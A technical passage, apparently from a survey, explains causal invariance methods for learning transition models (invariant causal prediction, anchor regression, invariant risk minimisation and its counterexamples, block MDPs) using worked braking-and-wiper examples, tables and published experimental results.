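Suppose a car's deceleration over the next step is the brake reading plus noise of variance 1, and the candidate inputs are the brake, the wipers and the radio volume. In the rainy log, the brake reading has variance 1, and the wiper reading is the brake reading plus independent noise of variance 1. In the dry log, drivers brake more sharply, so the brake reading has variance 4, and wiper use is independent of braking. The radio volume is independent of the other variables in both logs. With unlimited data, the regressions give the following results.

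| Input set | Rainy log | Dry log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 2 | Error variance 5 | Rejected |
| Wipers | Weight 0.5, error variance 1.5 | Weight 0, error variance 5 | Rejected |
| Brake | Weight 1, error variance 1 | Weight 1, error variance 1 | Accepted |
| Brake and wipers | Weights 1 and 0, error variance 1 | Weights 1 and 0, error variance 1 | Accepted |

Adding the radio volume to the set in any row doesn't change the result, so four of the eight possible sets pass. Only the brake is in all four, so ICP outputs the brake alone.

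The set of all three inputs also passes, and a general result explains why. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) proves that, under two conditions on the environments, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all of the target's parents and none of its descendants (its direct or indirect effects). In a transition model the inputs come before the target, so none of them can be a descendant. If the recorded state is complete, a dense model's full input set is therefore as invariant as the set of true parents. ICP only shows which inputs such a model could omit.

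### What the guarantee covers

Write S* for the true set of causes and Ŝ for the output. The guarantee is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

If the test doesn't reject S*, the intersection can't contain anything outside S*. The test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. This proof doesn't depend on the results for the other sets, so ICP needs no correction for the number of sets it tests.

The guarantee limits false inclusions but not omissions. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 random linear settings with 1,000 datasets each. ICP kept its rate of false inclusions to the intended 5 per cent, while the rates for every rival method reached 40 per cent or more. ICP did less well at finding the exact set of causes. It did best in 23 of the settings, while LiNGAM, a method that uses non-Gaussian noise to infer the direction of causal arrows, did best in 54.

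For a transition model, leaving out a cause is arguably a worse error than including a variable that isn't one, because more data can't make up for a masked cause. ICP's output is better read as a list of inputs to trust than as a complete list of inputs to keep.

Full recovery requires sufficiently varied environments. Peters and colleagues prove that intervening separately on every variable except the target is enough. Two environments can also suffice if the second changes the noise of all these variables at once, by random amounts.

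### Worst-case error and its price

Causal coefficients have an optimality property that doesn't depend on how anyone finds them. In a linear system, as Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, set out, they solve

min over b of max over F of E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²],

where F ranges over all interventions on the inputs X, however strong, but not on Y. With the causal coefficients, the error Y − Xᵀb consists only of the noise in Y's mechanism, which those interventions can't affect. With any other b, an intervention can push the inputs far in a direction where b is wrong, and the error grows without limit.

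The price is accuracy under mild shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a small example whose equations could describe a car:

X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y.

Let X be how hard the driver brakes and Y the deceleration. H is water on the road, which no sensor records. It drags on the tyres and also makes the driver brake harder. A is +1 for a heavy-footed driver and −1 for a light-footed one, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of braking is 1, but least squares gives 5/3, because hard braking is a sign of water. Now replace A with a new driver's habit, t. The mean squared error of a coefficient b is

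(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

| Shift t | Least squares (b = 5/3) | Anchor regression (b = 9/7) | Causal (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1, as in training | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error everywhere, but that error is lower than the error of least squares only when t exceeds 2, which is twice the greatest strength in the training data.

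Anchor regression is a compromise between the two. An anchor is a recorded variable that makes the data vary and that nothing else in the system influences, such as the driver's identity A. Let R = Y − Xb be the prediction error, and let R_A be the part of it that A predicts. The method minimises

E[(R − R_A)²] + γ · E[R_A²].

When A is an environment label, the second term penalises differences between the environments' average errors. Setting γ = 1 gives least squares. As γ grows, b approaches the instrumental-variable estimate, which here is the causal coefficient. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst-case error over shifts that are in the same directions as those the anchor caused in the training data and up to √γ times as strong. The middle column of the table uses γ = 5, so it has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to about 2.24. The result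 holds even if the anchor also affects Y or H directly, but a large γ then no longer recovers the causal coefficient.

Whether the compromise is worth making depends on who presses the brake. In the table a human still does, so braking still carries information about water. If a planner instead sets the brake to a value x without seeing the water, that link breaks. The error becomes 5 + (1 − b)²x², which b = 1 minimizes for every x. Anchor regression therefore suits forecasts for a slightly different driver, but such a planner needs the causal coefficient. If the log recorded H, a regression on both X and H would recover their true coefficients, 1 and 2, and remove the trade-off.

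Causal coefficients don't protect against every shift. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden variable instead of the input, and the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every shift strength they plot. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) shows that the causal function is optimal in the worst case if the interventions include ones that remove the confounding. Otherwise a different function may do better, but its distance from the causal function has a bound that depends on the strength of the confounding.

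### How ICP fails

**The environment acts on the target.** If an environment changes Y's mechanism, the true parents fail the invariance test. The other sets usually fail too, and the output is empty. An icy road therefore can't serve as an environment for learning what determines a car's speed. Peters and colleagues suggest a partial remedy when at most V environments act on the target: accept a set if it is invariant across all but V of the environments.

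This restriction matters more for a transition model than for a single prediction, because each next-step variable must serve as the target in turn. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) note in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* that this works only if the analyst knows which variables each intervention affected and, for each target, drops the data in which that target was intervened on. The problem does not arise with logs from different behaviour policies if the recorded state is complete, because the next-step mechanisms are then the same in all the logs.

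**A hidden confounder is present.** In the cup example, the two operators had opposite habits, so each grip's success rate differed between the logs and the set containing the grip fails the invariance test. The empty set passes because each operator succeeds with 35 per cent of cups overall. ICP therefore identifies no causes, even though the firm grip does help.

In this case the output is at least not false. More generally, hidden confounding weakens the guarantee. Under further assumptions, the output contains only ancestors of the target, which may affect it indirectly. Peters and colleagues also describe a test that tolerates hidden confounders if the environments don't affect them. But the test needs coefficients that ordinary regression can't supply, and a brute-force search for them takes time exponential in the number of inputs.

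**The environments are too few or too similar.** With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the output is always empty. The same can happen with two. If drivers in the dry log braked no more sharply than in the rain, deceleration would have a variance of 2 in both logs, the empty set would pass, and ICP would return nothing. The wipers would still behave quite differently in the two logs, but that doesn't help, because the causes themselves have to vary. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, observe that the output easily collapses to the empty set when there are too few interventions.

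ICP can fail to identify any cause when two inputs are nearly identical. Suppose the log contains both pedal pressure and brake-fluid pressure, which track each other closely in every environment. A finite log may not contain enough evidence to reject either one as the sole cause. Both single-input sets then pass the invariance test, and their intersection, which ICP outputs, is empty. A dense model would predict well with either reading as long as the two agreed.

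*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) points out that a linear test can reject the true set when the real relation is nonlinear, which can void the guarantee. The paper extends the tests to nonlinear relations and to environments that vary continuously.

**There can be too many sets to test.** Thirty candidate inputs have over a billion subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest screening the inputs with a sparse regression and limiting the size of the sets. Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any informative invariant set exists is NP-hard, even with two environments, linear relations and exactly known covariances, so no fast algorithm can handle every case unless P = NP.

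That is a worst-case result, and extra structure can help. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) finds the parents in polynomial time when the target's mechanism is a conjunction of conditions. Gu and colleagues' own estimator penalises each input by how much its inclusion makes predictions vary between environments. One setting moves the result smoothly from pooled least squares to the causal solution, and another limits the computation.

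The search is unnecessary for a transition model with a complete state. The full input set is already invariant, so the leave-one-out test that Wang and colleagues use is enough. That test needs only one comparison per input, although near-duplicate inputs cause problems here too. ICP is therefore most useful when the state is incomplete or when variables affect each other within a time step.

### Time series and differential equations

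The distribution of a time series often changes at unknown times, so the data have no environment labels. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters adapt ICP to this case by comparing blocks of time and testing whether the regression coefficients and the noise variance stay constant. For linear relations with Gaussian noise, their version keeps the same coverage guarantee.

Every regression includes the recent past of all the variables, and the search covers only causes that act within the same time step. Pfister and colleagues note that when there are no such instantaneous effects, ordinary regression can already be used to infer causal relations from the time order. The method is therefore most relevant to slowly sampled systems, such as a robot that is logged once a second but whose joints push on each other many times in between.

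The method also needs the system to change in ways its tests can detect. Pfister and colleagues applied it to monthly data on the euro–Swiss franc exchange rate from 1999 to 2017, with nine candidate causes. The averages and coefficients were so steady that tests of them could not reject the empty set, and only tests of the noise variance could. A later paper, *SpaceTime* (Mameche, Cornanguer and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that jointly finds the moments of change and the causal graph from several time series.

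Pfister, Bauer and Peters (2018), in *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems*, apply invariance to differential equations, where the target is a rate of change:

dY/dt = f(X_S).

They observe that the intersection of stable models is not necessarily a good predictor, so their method, CausalKinetiX, ranks whole models instead. For each candidate model and each experiment, it draws two smooth curves through the measurements of Y. Curve A follows the data freely. For curve B, the program fits the model to all the other experiments, predicts the slopes in this one, and forces the curve to have those slopes. The score is the average of

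(error of B − error of A) / error of A.

A low score means a law learned in some experiments also describes the others. Pfister, Bauer and Peters prove that, with enough repetitions and finely spaced measurements, every invariant model outranks every non-invariant one.

They tested CausalKinetiX on a metabolic network with 411 metabolites, measured at 11 time points under five experimental conditions. The method cut the possible terms to 100 and searched all three-term models built from them. On the data used for fitting, its average error was 0.96, worse than the 0.83 of a conventional ten-term model. When they refitted each model to four conditions and predicted the fifth, CausalKinetiX had an error of 1.41, against 2.95 for the ten-term model and 3.45 for a conventional three-term model. The three-term comparison suggests that the advantage does not come from using fewer terms. But they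 had used all five conditions to select the models' structure, so the fifth was not wholly new. The conventional models were also differential equations with few terms, not neural networks.

*Discovering Physics Laws of Dynamical Systems via Invariant Function Learning* (2025) uses neural networks and allows both the form of the equation and its coefficients to differ between environments. It aims to extract the part of the law that all the environments share.

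### Block MDPs

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies ICP to reinforcement learning. A block MDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives observations instead of the underlying state, but each observation comes from only one state. The environments share their states, dynamics and rewards but differ in how the states appear, as when someone moves a robot's camera. This observation shift loses no information about the state.

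The method looks for a state abstraction, a reduced description of the state that keeps what matters for the task. It uses ICP to find the causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and so on until it finds no new ones. These variables, the reward's ancestors, make up the abstraction. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Predicting later rewards also requires their velocities, so the abstraction includes all four.

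Zhang and colleagues prove that two observations with the same values for these ancestors have the same expected reward and the same distribution over the ancestors' next values. In the linear case, ICP finds the ancestors with high probability if the environments vary enough. The proof also assumes that variables don't affect each other within a time step and that each environment intervenes on a single variable.

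To keep the dynamics shared, the interventions must fall outside the reward's ancestors, but ICP also needs the ancestors' distributions to vary across environments. Interventions outside the ancestors don't affect them, so if the starting states are identical and the policy ignores the irrelevant variables, each ancestor has the same distribution in every environment. The empty set then passes the invariance test, and ICP returns no variables. The variation must come from another source, such as different starting states or behaviour policies.

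Even a correct abstraction doesn't remove the need for coverage. Zhang and colleagues bound the model's average error in a new environment by

δ + 2L · W,

where δ bounds the error in the training environment, L measures how sharply the dynamics respond to the retained variables, and W is the distance between the old and new distributions of those variables. Changes in the background leave W at zero, but a policy that visits new states makes it larger.

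Their simplest experiment has three variables:

x₁' = x₁ + ε₁, x₂' = x₂ + ε₂ and x₃' = x₂ + ε₃.

The current value of x₃ influences nothing. Using data from three training environments with different noise, ICP kept x₁ and x₂. Zhang and colleagues then fitted one linear predictor to those two variables and another to all three, and tested both in environments that forced x₃ to new values. The two-variable model had no generalisation error, while the three-variable model's error became very large. As in the wiper example, fitting to a finite log leaves a small weight on the irrelevant input, which produces a large error when x₃ takes an extreme value.

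For images, Zhang and colleagues replace the search over sets with a neural network. An encoder produces a compact state, a shared model predicts how that state changes, and a separate part of the network handles whatever is specific to each environment. They train a classifier to predict the environment from the compact state, and train the encoder to make the classifier fail. They trained this system on a simulated running cheetah with two background colours and tested it on two others. Over ten runs, it had lower prediction error than both IRM and a model trained on the pooled data. In a cart-and-pole task, they added an input equal to one or two times a true state variable in training and three times that variable in testing. The gap between training and test performance was much smaller than for either alternative.

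These results are encouraging, but ICP's guarantee does not extend to the neural version, which never tests whether a conditional distribution is invariant. The neural version instead trains the compact state so that a classifier cannot identify the environment from it, which pushes the state towards the same distribution in every environment. This is harmless when only the background changes. But if running were faster in one environment than in another, the same training would favour discarding speed, even though speed is a cause of the next state.

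## Theory: invariant risk minimisation and its counterexamples

ICP searches over subsets of its inputs, which doesn't work for camera images. Each pixel can depend on both the causes of the target and irrelevant parts of the scene, so no subset of pixels isolates the causes. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) replaced the search with a training objective. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network to represent the raw input, favouring representations for which the same predictor is best in every environment.

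Their motivating example has one cause and one effect of the target Y:

X₁ = noise of variance σ², Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

X₁ could be how hard a driver brakes, Y the car's deceleration, and X₂ the reading of a cheap accelerometer. The value of σ² differs between environments. Least squares gives these coefficients:

| Inputs used | σ² = 1 | σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
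| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/5 and 4/5 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone keeps the same coefficient as σ² changes. The weight on the accelerometer grows with σ² because the accelerometer's own noise stays constant. If the accelerometer later breaks, any predictor that uses it can have arbitrarily large errors.

ICP rejects the true cause, X₁, here because it compares whole error distributions, and the noise in Y has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Forcing the representation to have the same distribution in every environment, as the neural method for block MDPs does, would also fail because the spread of X₁ changes. IRM only requires the average of Y, given the representation, to be the same in each environment.

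### The constraint and its practical substitute

IRM is a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all w̄, for every training environment e.

Φ turns the raw input into a representation, w turns the representation into a prediction, and R_e is the average loss in environment e. The constraint means that refitting w to any single environment would not improve the predictions there. A Φ that keeps X₂ violates the constraint, because the best weight on X₂ differs between environments.

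Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, so the whole is very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues simplify it by turning the constraint into a penalty, restricting w to linear functions, and finally fixing w at the number 1, so that Φ makes the prediction by itself. The result is IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ · [dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]² }.

The derivative measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would reduce the loss in environment e. For squared loss, it is zero exactly when

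E_e[(Φ(X) − Y) · Φ(X)] = 0.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that when Φ and w are both linear, fixing w does not change which predictors satisfy the constraint. Fixing w matters much more when Φ is nonlinear, because the original constraint rules out a predictor if any refitting of w would improve it in some environment, whereas IRMv1 only tests rescaling. A finite λ also allows small violations, and the penalised problem is non-convex, so the result of training can depend on the starting point. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether non-invariant predictors could pass IRMv1's weaker test.

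### How many environments the linear case needs

Their positive theorem covers linear systems. The observed input is a linear mixture of two hidden parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Y is a linear function of Z₁ plus independent noise, while Z₂ may correlate with both Z₁ and that noise. Some linear map must be able to recover Z₁ from the mixture. Let d be the number of observed inputs and r the rank of Φ, meaning the number of independent directions it keeps. If there are more than

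d − r + d/r

sufficiently different training environments, any Φ of rank r that satisfies the constraint in all of them also satisfies it in every other valid environment. A valid environment can change anything except the average of Y given its causes, though the variance of Y's noise must stay within a finite range. With ten inputs, the theorem requires more than 7 environments if r = 5 and more than 19 if r = 1.

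Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that no result connects the rank of Φ to what the objective selects. They give an exact threshold for a classification problem with labels y = ±1. Some features have the same relation to y in every environment, while the means and variances of d_e "environmental" features change between environments. With more than d_e environments, and barring degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint and has a non-zero classifier ignores the environmental features. With d_e or fewer, if the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, so the exact solution to IRM is not the invariant predictor.

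IRM can accept a combination of environmental features even when each feature's relation to the outcome changes between logs. Let y be +1 if a car is about to slow down and −1 otherwise, and let the environmental features be wiper speed and headlight brightness, each with independent noise of variance 1. In the first log, their averages are 1 and 0.5 when y = +1, with the signs reversed when y = −1. In the second log, the averages are 0.5 and 1. Neither feature has a stable relation to y, but their sum has an average of ±1.5 and a variance of 2 in both logs. The best weight on the sum is therefore 2 × 1.5 / 2 = 1.5 in both, and IRM accepts it. A third log with both averages at 0.2 would expose the problem, because the best weight there is 0.4.

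Collecting more environments than there are spurious variables may be feasible for a robot described by a dozen numbers, but for images the number of spurious variables, d_e, could be in the thousands.

### A nonlinear predictor that only looks invariant

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that incurs almost no penalty but still fails after a shift. They draw a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all its data. The representation keeps only the invariant features inside these balls and all features outside them, where the predictor makes the same predictions as ERM.

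When the environmental features have variance 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 500 environmental features and ε = 1.5, that is about two points in ten million. The penalty shrinks in proportion to p², so no realistic dataset would distinguish this predictor from the invariant one. In a new environment whose typical features lie well outside all the balls, almost every prediction is the one ERM would make. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error rate exceeds 97.5 per cent, less a small correction.

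This proves that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The result could still apply to a vision-based world model, because footage from three fixed camera positions may also barely overlap.

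### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that needs only two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂. Both are noisy copies of the label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ is flipped with probability 0.1 in every environment, while X₂ is flipped with probability β, which varies between environments. This is a simplified version of Coloured MNIST, the image task on which Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRMv1, with X₁ as the digit's shape and X₂ as its colour. The training environments have β = 0.2 and 0.25, and the test environment has β = 0.9, so the colour usually disagrees with the label at test time.

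| Predictor | Output when X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | Output when X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on the colour even more than ERM does. To see why, call the two outputs in the table a and b, and let the outputs for X₁ = −1 mirror them. The IRMv1 condition becomes

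a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so if they are equal at two values of β, they are equal at all values. The solutions are a = b = 0, a = b = 0.8, and a pair with a + b = 1.25, which gives 0.96 and 0.29 in either order. Adding more environments of this kind can't rule out the bad solutions because they satisfy the condition in every one. IRMv1 selects the solution with the lowest training loss, which is a bad one unless the average β in training is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

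The bad solution passes IRMv1's check because IRMv1 tests only one weighted average of the errors, in which they cancel. When the solution outputs 0.29, the true average of Y is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so it predicts too low. When it outputs 0.96, the true averages are 0.95 and 0.93, so it predicts slightly too high. Full IRM checks each output separately, so these errors would not cancel.

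The failure depends on the flip probabilities. In the original Coloured MNIST setting, where X₁ flips a quarter of the time and β is 0.1 and 0.2, IRMv1 finds the right predictor. The failure was also less severe when Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits in the failing setting. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the gap became more visible when the network processed shape and colour separately. They also point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tuned IRMv1 partly on performance in the test environment, which a real user couldn't do.

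Full IRM requires exact invariance, which finite samples never have. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which X₁ flips with probability 0.25 and β is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With exact probabilities, both full IRM and the λ → ∞ limit of IRMv1 find the right predictor. They then changed each probability by at most 0.005, about as much as sampling might, and the IRMv1 limit returned zero for every input. A finite λ can tolerate this noise, but there is no principled way to choose it. If λ is too large for the sample, the model still returns zero for every input, and if it is too small, the model is close to ERM.

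### Repairs and what they assume

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in loss between environments by minimising the total loss plus a multiple of the variance of R_e across e. REx is simpler than IRMv1, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that it is one of a group of methods that need the whole distribution of Y given the representation to be invariant, not just its average. REx can fail when only the average is invariant, as in the accelerometer example. Predicting Y = X₁ gives a squared error of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Predicting Y = X₂ gives an error of 1 in both, and no other linear rule has equal errors. A strong enough REx penalty would therefore select the accelerometer and ignore the brake. REx is better suited to systems whose noise is about the same in every environment. Rosenfeld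 and colleagues also show that their own counterexamples apply to REx and similar objectives.

Information-bottleneck IRM, which Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a penalty on the amount of information in the representation. In the ICP example, the set containing both the brake and the wipers was as invariant as the brake alone, so invariance gave no reason to drop the wipers. The information penalty favours using the brake alone. This approach assumes that the causes improve prediction enough to outweigh the penalty for including them. If the penalty is too strong, it will remove weak causes along with the irrelevant inputs.

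Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, try to recover the hidden variables before making any predictions. Their method, iCaRL, has three stages:

1. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses observations into a few hidden variables, using the target and the environment label as extra information.
2. It tests pairs of hidden variables. Two causes of Y become more dependent on each other once Y is known, and under the method's assumptions no other pair does.
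3. It fits a predictor to the causes it has found.

They prove that, with unlimited data, the first stage recovers the true variables up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one, and that the final predictor is optimal in the worst case. The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that there are no hidden confounders, that the hidden variables follow an exponential-family distribution given the target and environment, and that these distributions vary enough. The process that turns hidden variables into observations must also be the same in every environment, which excludes observation shifts such as a moved camera.

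The experiments are less encouraging than the theorem. Lu and colleagues used the cause-and-effect example with no noise in Y, passed X₁ and X₂ through a random neural network, and increased the noise in X₂ from at most 2 in training to 100 in the test. The mean squared error was 28 for iCaRL, 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. Always predicting zero would have given an error of only 1, because Y has a variance of 1 in this set-up. When the observations were linear, ERM and IRM had no error, while iCaRL had an error of 1.0, no better than always predicting zero.

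More recent work has extended IRM without removing these conditions. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies IRM to unlabelled data. Fokoué (2026) states in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that any solution of the IRM problem recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. The proof relies on Arjovsky and colleagues' theory and on the link between invariance and mechanisms. The diversity condition is difficult to meet, since even in the linear case it can require more environments than there are spurious features.

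### IRM in control

Two groups have applied the idea to policies instead of transition models. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, look for a representation on which one policy is optimal in every training environment. They build on *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which gives each environment its own predictor and averages the predictors. Training updates each predictor in turn to improve the average's performance in that predictor's environment. When no such update helps, the average is an invariant predictor. This equivalence also holds for nonlinear models, but as Lu and colleagues point out, it guarantees invariance only across the training environments.

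Sonar and colleagues tested their method on three tasks:

- **Linear control with distractors.** The sensors returned the 20-dimensional state along with 1,000 distractor readings, which scrambled the state differently in each environment. With two training environments, the average cost in a new one was 79 for the invariant policy and 98 for ordinary gradient descent. With ten, the costs were 43 and 69. A controller that saw the true state had a cost of 32.
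- **Coloured keys.** An agent in a small grid had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and faced grey ones in the test. The invariant policy earned an average reward of 0.85, against 0.80 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its results also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.12.
- **Doors.** A simulated robot trained on doors with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1, and was tested at 1.1 to 1.5. At 1.1, it opened 99.0 per cent of doors, against 96.6 for PPO. At 1.5, the figures were 81.0 and 78.2, with standard deviations of about 13 points over five runs.

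The distractor result is the most convincing, and it tests the kind of change IRM is meant to handle, where irrelevant inputs vary while the dynamics stay the same. The door task involves a mechanism shift, and the differences there are small compared with the spread between runs. Still, all five invariant runs learned to hook the handle properly, while three of the five PPO runs pushed with the outside of the hook, which works less reliably on stiff doors.

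Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) tested IRMv1 more directly in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*. They added its penalty to four existing methods for imitating an expert from recorded data. On simulated control tasks with added spurious inputs, the penalty generally didn't help and made training less stable. They also used intensive-care records, with 2,000 patient trajectories per environment, to predict when clinicians would put a patient on a ventilator. They added a variable that matched the clinician's decision 10 or 20 per cent of the time in training, so its opposite was a strong clue. In the test, the variable matched the decision 80 per cent of the time. The IRMv1 penalty raised test accuracy for one method, from 78.3 to 79.1 per cent, and lowered it for the other three.

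Their own method reached 85.5 per cent. Like the method for block MDPs, it trains a representation from which a classifier can't identify the environment, instead of using IRM's constraint. This approach suits their data, where only the added variable changes, but it would fail in the accelerometer example.

The closest test of IRM on learned dynamics is the running-cheetah experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline. IRM's prediction error started much higher than that of the other methods and fell slowly, and the researchers found IRM "very brittle to tune in practice".

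### What counts as an environment for a transition model

Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the way a dataset is divided matters. Two random halves of a log have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing, and shuffling records from different sources destroys the information IRM needs. Dividing the data by an arbitrary variable can create new correlations. For a robot, splitting a log into successful and failed attempts would be a mistake because it selects records by their outcome. The day, laboratory, camera position and behaviour policy are safer variables to divide by, as long as the mechanism being learned doesn't change with them.

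Behaviour policies are the easiest of these to vary. But if the state is complete, the transition law is the same under every policy, so a flexible ERM model that learns the average next state already satisfies IRM's constraint and has the lowest possible loss. With enough data, IRM and ERM give the same answer. Using several policies still helps by covering more states and actions, but ERM on the pooled data provides that benefit without IRM's penalty.

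IRM is more useful when the state is incomplete. Suppose two drivers can't see standing water and brake without regard to it, but their cars have automatic wipers that respond to rain. One driver leaves the wipers on automatic, and the other often switches them on to clear dust. The relation between the pedals and deceleration is the same for both drivers, but the wipers are better evidence of water in the first driver's log than in the second's. IRM would drop the wipers, and ERM would give them some weight. For IRM to do this, the drivers' policies must differ in how they affect the spurious variable, and pedal use must not depend on the hidden variable under either policy.

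If the policies do respond to the hidden variable, IRM can discard the action. In the cup example, where the two operators had opposite habits, IRM, like ICP, ignores the grip and predicts a success rate of 0.35 for both grips. IRMv1 gives the same answer when λ is very large. Pooling two equally large logs gives the correct interventional rates, 0.30 for the normal grip and 0.40 for the firm one, but only because the operators' opposite habits happen to cancel. If the first operator had supplied nine tenths of the data, the pooled rates would be 0.43 and 0.27, and a planner would choose the wrong grip. IRM would still predict 0.35 for both grips, so the planner would have no basis for choosing between them.

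## Theory: error bounds for causal models and the converse theorem

ICP and IRM are meant to identify which inputs are causes. Zhu and colleagues assume the causes are already known, and they bound the error that the other inputs add to a linear model trained on a fixed log. The journal version, *Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), traces the spurious relations to the preferences of the policy that gathered the data.

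### How ridge regression splits the weight

The wiper rules put weight λ on the wipers and β − λg on the brake. In their first lemma, Zhu and colleagues treat all these rules as fitting the rainy log equally well, which makes least squares ill-posed, meaning it has no single best answer. This is strictly true only if ε, the wipers' independent noise, is zero. Otherwise the weight on the wipers adds λ²σ_ε² to the mean squared error, where σ_ε² is the variance of ε, so λ = 0 fits best by a tiny margin.

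The usual cure is ridge regression, which applies weight decay to a linear model. It minimises

average of (prediction − y)² + k · (sum of squared weights),

and the penalty k picks out a single λ. If σ_c² is the variance of the causal input, the solution is

λ = β g k σ_c² / (σ_c² σ_ε² + k(σ_c² + g²σ_c² + σ_ε²) + k²).

Zhu and colleagues set k = σ_ε²/β², citing a formula by Hoerl and Kennard from 1970. This gives

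λ = β g / (β² + g² + 1 + (σ_ε²/σ_c²)(1 + 1/β²)),

which always lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The closer the wipers track the brake, the larger λ becomes in absolute value.

In the simplest case, β and g are both 1 and the correlation in training is nearly perfect. Then λ is 1/3, so the brake gets a weight of 2/3 and the wipers get 1/3. When the two readings agree, the prediction is right. If the brake reading is 1 and the wiper reading is −1 (both measured from their averages), the model predicts 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, but the true deceleration is 1.

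The one-third depends on Zhu and colleagues' choice of penalty, which they tie to the noise in the spurious input. The usual formula uses the noise in the target instead. When k and σ_ε² are both small compared with σ_c², the weight on the wipers is about k / (σ_ε² + 2k), so it depends only on the ratio of k to σ_ε².

| k ÷ σ_ε² | Weight on brake | Weight on wipers | Prediction when the wipers flip (truth: 1) |
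|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 1 (Zhu and colleagues' choice) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited (σ_ε² = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last row is the case of exactly perfect correlation, where even a vanishingly small penalty splits the weight equally.

More data can move a model up this table. If the penalty applies to the total squared error of n records, its share per record shrinks as 1/n. With a total penalty of 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.01 in the wipers, a log of 1,000 records belongs in the row for 10, and a log of 100,000 in the row for 0.1. Unlimited data therefore recover the causal solution if the wipers have any independent noise. But if k stays fixed per record, as in Zhu and colleagues' objective, the split remains however long the log gets.

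### From prediction error to policy evaluation

Zhu and colleagues bound the expected absolute error of a prediction by

X_max · |λ| · (|g| + 1) + ε_c,

where X_max is the largest value an input can take and ε_c is a limit on the noise in the target. In the flipped example, ignoring noise, the bound is 1 × 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, which is exactly the error the model makes.

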